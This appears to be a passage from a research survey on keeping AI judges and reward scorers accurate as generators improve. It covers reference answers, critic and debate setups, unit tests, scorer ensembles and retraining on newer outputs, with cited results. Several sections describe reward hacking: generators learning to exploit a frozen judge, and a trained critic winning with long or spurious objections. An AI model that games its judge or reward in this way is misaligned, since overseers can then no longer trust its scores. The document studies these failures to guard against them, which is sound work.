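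A reference answer makes the judge's task easier, because the judge only has to check whether an answer agrees with one known to be right, rather than work out whether it is right. The judge should then be able to detect a wrong conclusion even if it is well presented or comes from an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models. Five of those models then judged whether each answer was correct, except for the 14% on which the experts had reached no clear verdict. The table shows the five judges' average agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

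| Reference given to the judge | κ on questions the judge could answer | κ on questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| The judge's own answer | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| A human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves, unless they were given a correct reference answer. With one, they agreed with the experts about as well on those questions as on the others, so their main problem had been not knowing the answer.

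The judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a supplied reference. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own answer as the reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. A scorer that generates its own reference therefore helps least on questions the judge can't answer, which is where it most needs help.

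A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick's team put a mistake in each reference but kept its style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' κ was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. The wrong references mostly made judges reject right answers. Using GPT-4o's own answers as references, once people had verified them, gave a κ of 0.61, so checking a machine-written reference may be nearly as useful as writing one. Machine-written references do need checking, since 15 of the 40 that came with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

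If generators become more capable than a frozen judge, the judge will have to grade more answers to questions it cannot solve. These results suggest that its verdicts would be unreliable without reference answers. However, the study did not compare weak and strong generators, and its judges date from 2024.

References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, instructs its judges to accept legally sound departures from the reference solution, but they must then rely on their own legal knowledge again. The benchmark also has judges mark the reference solution to a different case. That solution is well written but answers the wrong question, so a high mark would reveal a judge that rewards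 good form.

A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, is a looser kind of reference. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's grades and those of experts from 0.204 to 0.627. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used when the judge had no rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Reference answers also take time to produce. Writing and checking each of Krumdick's finance questions and its reference took about an hour. That is practical for a test set, but not for every new question a user asks.

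### Critics and debate

A critic is a model that examines an answer and produces an argument that the answer is right or wrong. The judge receives this argument with the answer, and may catch a subtle mistake because the critic pointed it out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answers and also acted as critic, while the weaker one judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to settle which answers were right, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require an exact grid of colours. The judge worked in four formats:

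- **Answer only:** the judge sees the problem and the answer, as in ordinary single-output scoring.
- **Consultancy:** the generator also argues for its answer.
- **Critic's opening:** the judge sees the answer and the critic's first assessment of it.
- **Full debate:** the generator and the critic both argue, over two rounds.

The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every answer. Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs, with no detectable difference for the other two. The arguments after the critic's opening had no measurable further effect, so the table compares that opening with the answer alone. Errors are shares of all verdicts.

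| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +18.5 | 17.0% → 7.9% | 4.7% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | 13.3% → 9.2% | 10.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | 16.0% → 19.2% | 21.0% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | −1.6 | 13.0% → 14.9% | 3.7% → 3.2% |
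| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | +2.3 | 11.3% → 11.1% | 13.8% → 11.4% |

The changes in macro-F1 for the last two pairs were not statistically significant.

For the first pair, about 26% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 64% of these on its own and 30% with the critic's help. For the Opus pair, the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The judge accepted slightly more wrong ones, a difference of only about four puzzles.

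In 14 of the 20 combinations of pair and format, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. More than 60% of the answers were right in every pair, so the judges had fewer chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, yet accepting wrong answers was usually the more common mistake. This strongly suggests that the judges were lenient, but it does not show that judges become more lenient as generators improve.

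According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Neither condition held for the two pairs that showed no gain. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. Another language model classified these verdicts, with no human check. In one debate, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the judge accepted the program anyway, wrongly claiming that it had a special case for 0.

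Critics also help less when the judge is already good. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as judge raised macro-F1 on the answer alone from 66.1 to 80.1, but macro-F1 with a critic stayed at 84.7. The gain from the critic therefore fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the gain, to 10.1 points, so the critic had partly been making up for a prompt that weakened the judge.

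It is uncertain whether critics can keep up as generators improve. Elasky's team cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. The team also cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods, including debate, and found that all of them succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

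A critic can also reduce exploitation during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths with a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With the judge alone, approval rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The generator's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

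Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower learning alone could have delayed exploitation, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

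### Tests and proof checkers

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so tidy code and confident comments don't affect the result. A proof checker checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. This determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what its author meant.

Unit tests are less conclusive, because they cover only the inputs someone chose. If a bug affects one input in ten, three randomly chosen tests would miss it 73% of the time, while 105 tests would almost certainly catch it. If the bug affects one input in a thousand, even 105 tests would miss it 90% of the time. If better generators leave mainly rare bugs, a fixed set of tests will accept a larger share of their wrong programs, as a frozen judge might, but the cause will be the rarity of the bugs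 rather than how plausible the programs look.

Weak tests are common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25 to 28.5% of the tasks examined had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then measured how such tests affect training, using 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. One group of models was rewarded for passing these tests, and the other for passing a replacement set of about 105 tests per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs per group.

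On tasks where the original tests were known to be weak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. But after 400 training steps, the two groups' success on new problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points, and with 95% confidence the difference was no more than 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set did not grow during training. Most of the recurring errors already appeared in the untrained models' output.

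This result is much milder than the collapse seen when generators train against AI judges. One possible reason is that a gap in a test set lets through particular wrong programs for one task, whereas a way of presenting answers that persuades a judge can work on any question. Zhang limits the claim to small models and short training, so a more capable generator might still learn to exploit weak tests.

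Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the larger test set. This share predicted well where training would reward failing programs (rank correlation 0.80). The method requires a better set of tests, which a developer could instead use as the reward.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Elasky and colleagues examined the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, and an automated review found 358 faulty tests and 243 that were too weak. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Faulty tests can also distort the evaluation of other remedies. In the team's earlier experiments on this benchmark, the judge's measured false acceptance rate was 90% when it saw a debate and 30%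 when it saw only the answer. They traced the difference to ambiguous tasks and bad tests, so some of the programs counted as false acceptances were probably correct.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers that rate the same output. A system can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three scorers give answer A 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and give answer B 0.6 each. The average favours A, while the lowest score favours B. Taking the lowest score protects against errors that only some of the scorers overrate, but one overly strict scorer can then block a good answer.

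Averaging reduces independent errors. If each scorer's errors have variance σ² and any two scorers' errors correlate at ρ, the average of k scorers has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Five scorers cut the variance to a fifth of its original value when ρ = 0, but only to 0.6 of it when ρ = 0.5, and in that case adding more scorers can never cut it below half. In the earlier example of choosing among 100 outputs, one scorer picked an output 1.77 standard deviations above average, while the best available was at 2.51. Five scorers with independent errors would pick one at 2.29. With ρ = 0.5, five would pick one at 1.98, and an unlimited number would pick one at only 2.05.

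In the first large tests, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not fall when the system used each answer's lowest score from the ensemble or penalised disagreement between the models. It did fall when the system simply averaged the scores and 25% of the training labels were noisy. During reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the fall in quality but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely.

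*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources needed by giving one shared network several output layers, and reported results as good as those of a full ensemble. But scorers that share most of a network may also share more errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that earlier studies found ensembles most useful when their members already differed before training on preference data. One of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), showed that an ensemble keeps the errors that all its reward models share.

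The 2026 paper separates two kinds of shared error. If every scorer overrates all answers to one prompt by the same amount, selection among those answers does not change. But if every scorer overrates the same type of answer, such as those with good form, a generator can exploit that bias however many scorers there are. Measuring disagreement between scorers does not reveal this second error, because they all make it.

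Combining judges can still make grading more accurate. *GPBam* cites a study of German law exams in which pooling three models' marks raised agreement with experts by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Those judges had the full grading context. Pooling newer judges might help less, since more accurate language models tend to share more of their errors. However, none of these studies compared ensembles over successive generations of generators.

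### Retraining on newer outputs

Refreshing a scorer means collecting outputs from the current generator, labelling them and adding them to the scorer's training data. This exposes the scorer to unfamiliar errors. It can also reduce the scorer's reliance on form if the new examples include wrong answers that are well formed and correct answers that are plainly presented.

Some examples teach much more than others. In Bradley-Terry training, the strength of the correction from each pair is proportional to

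1 − P(chosen beats rejected)

The strength of the training update is 0.01 when the scorer already gives the right answer a 99% chance of winning, and 0.8, or 80 times as much, when it gives the right answer only a 20% chance. Developers therefore look for wrong answers that the current scorer rates highly.

Singh and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence on refreshing a scorer's training data, because EnQA also differed from older protein scorers in other ways, which makes the effect of its new data hard to isolate. Training on strong generators' answers recovered some of the accuracy that Singh's judges had lost, but neither study refreshed a scorer repeatedly as new generators appeared. Judges trained on strong answers usually did worse on weak ones, so developers who still need to score older generators should probably keep some of the old data. Kenton and colleagues suggest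 that debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than continually updating a reward model, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

Refreshing a scorer's training data depends on correct labels, and answers chosen as hard wrong answers are especially likely to be mislabelled. Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 answers as wrong, but 50 of them are actually right. If the scorer rates 20% of the truly wrong answers and 90% of the right ones highly, the hard wrong answers selected will include 190 that are wrong and 45 that are right. About 19% of the selected answers are then mislabelled, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. As a generator improves, fewer of its answers are truly wrong, so the proportion of mistaken labels can rise further.

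In Zhang's programming study, the main model produced 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. A detailed audit confirmed only 48% of them as wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. A scorer trained to reject all 2,821 would have learned to reject many acceptable programs.

People cannot always supply better labels. In Krumdick's study, all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, even though the finance annotators had reference solutions. AI judges can label more answers, but their verdicts were little better than chance on questions they could not solve. Zhang also cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of verified labels needed to measure that model's accuracy.

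Protein scorers have an advantage here, because experiments can determine a structure however good the predictors become. Programming and formal mathematics have partial equivalents in tests and proof checkers. Open-ended writing, advice and research proposals have no comparable source of labels, and refreshing the training data may pass the labeller's mistakes on to the new scorer.

| Remedy | Information added | Measured effect | Known failure |
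|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A verified solution | Krumdick and colleagues: κ rose from 0.12 to 0.65 on questions the judges could not answer | A wrong or incomplete reference makes judges reject right answers |
| Critic's opening | Another model's assessment | Elasky and colleagues: macro-F1 rose by 14 to 18.5 points for three pairs, with no clear change for two | The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge does not check its claims |
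| Debate during training | Objections from a critic trained alongside the generator | Kenton and colleagues: peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% | The critic learns to exploit the judge |
| More thorough unit tests | Results on more inputs | Zhang: success on new problems changed by only 0.20 percentage points | Tests miss rare bugs or reject correct programs |
| Several scorers | Ratings with partly different errors | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: no fall in quality under best-of-n with the lowest score | Shared errors remain |
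| New training data | Labelled outputs from newer generators | Singh and colleagues: up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate on strong generators' answers | Wrong labels, and weaker results on older outputs |
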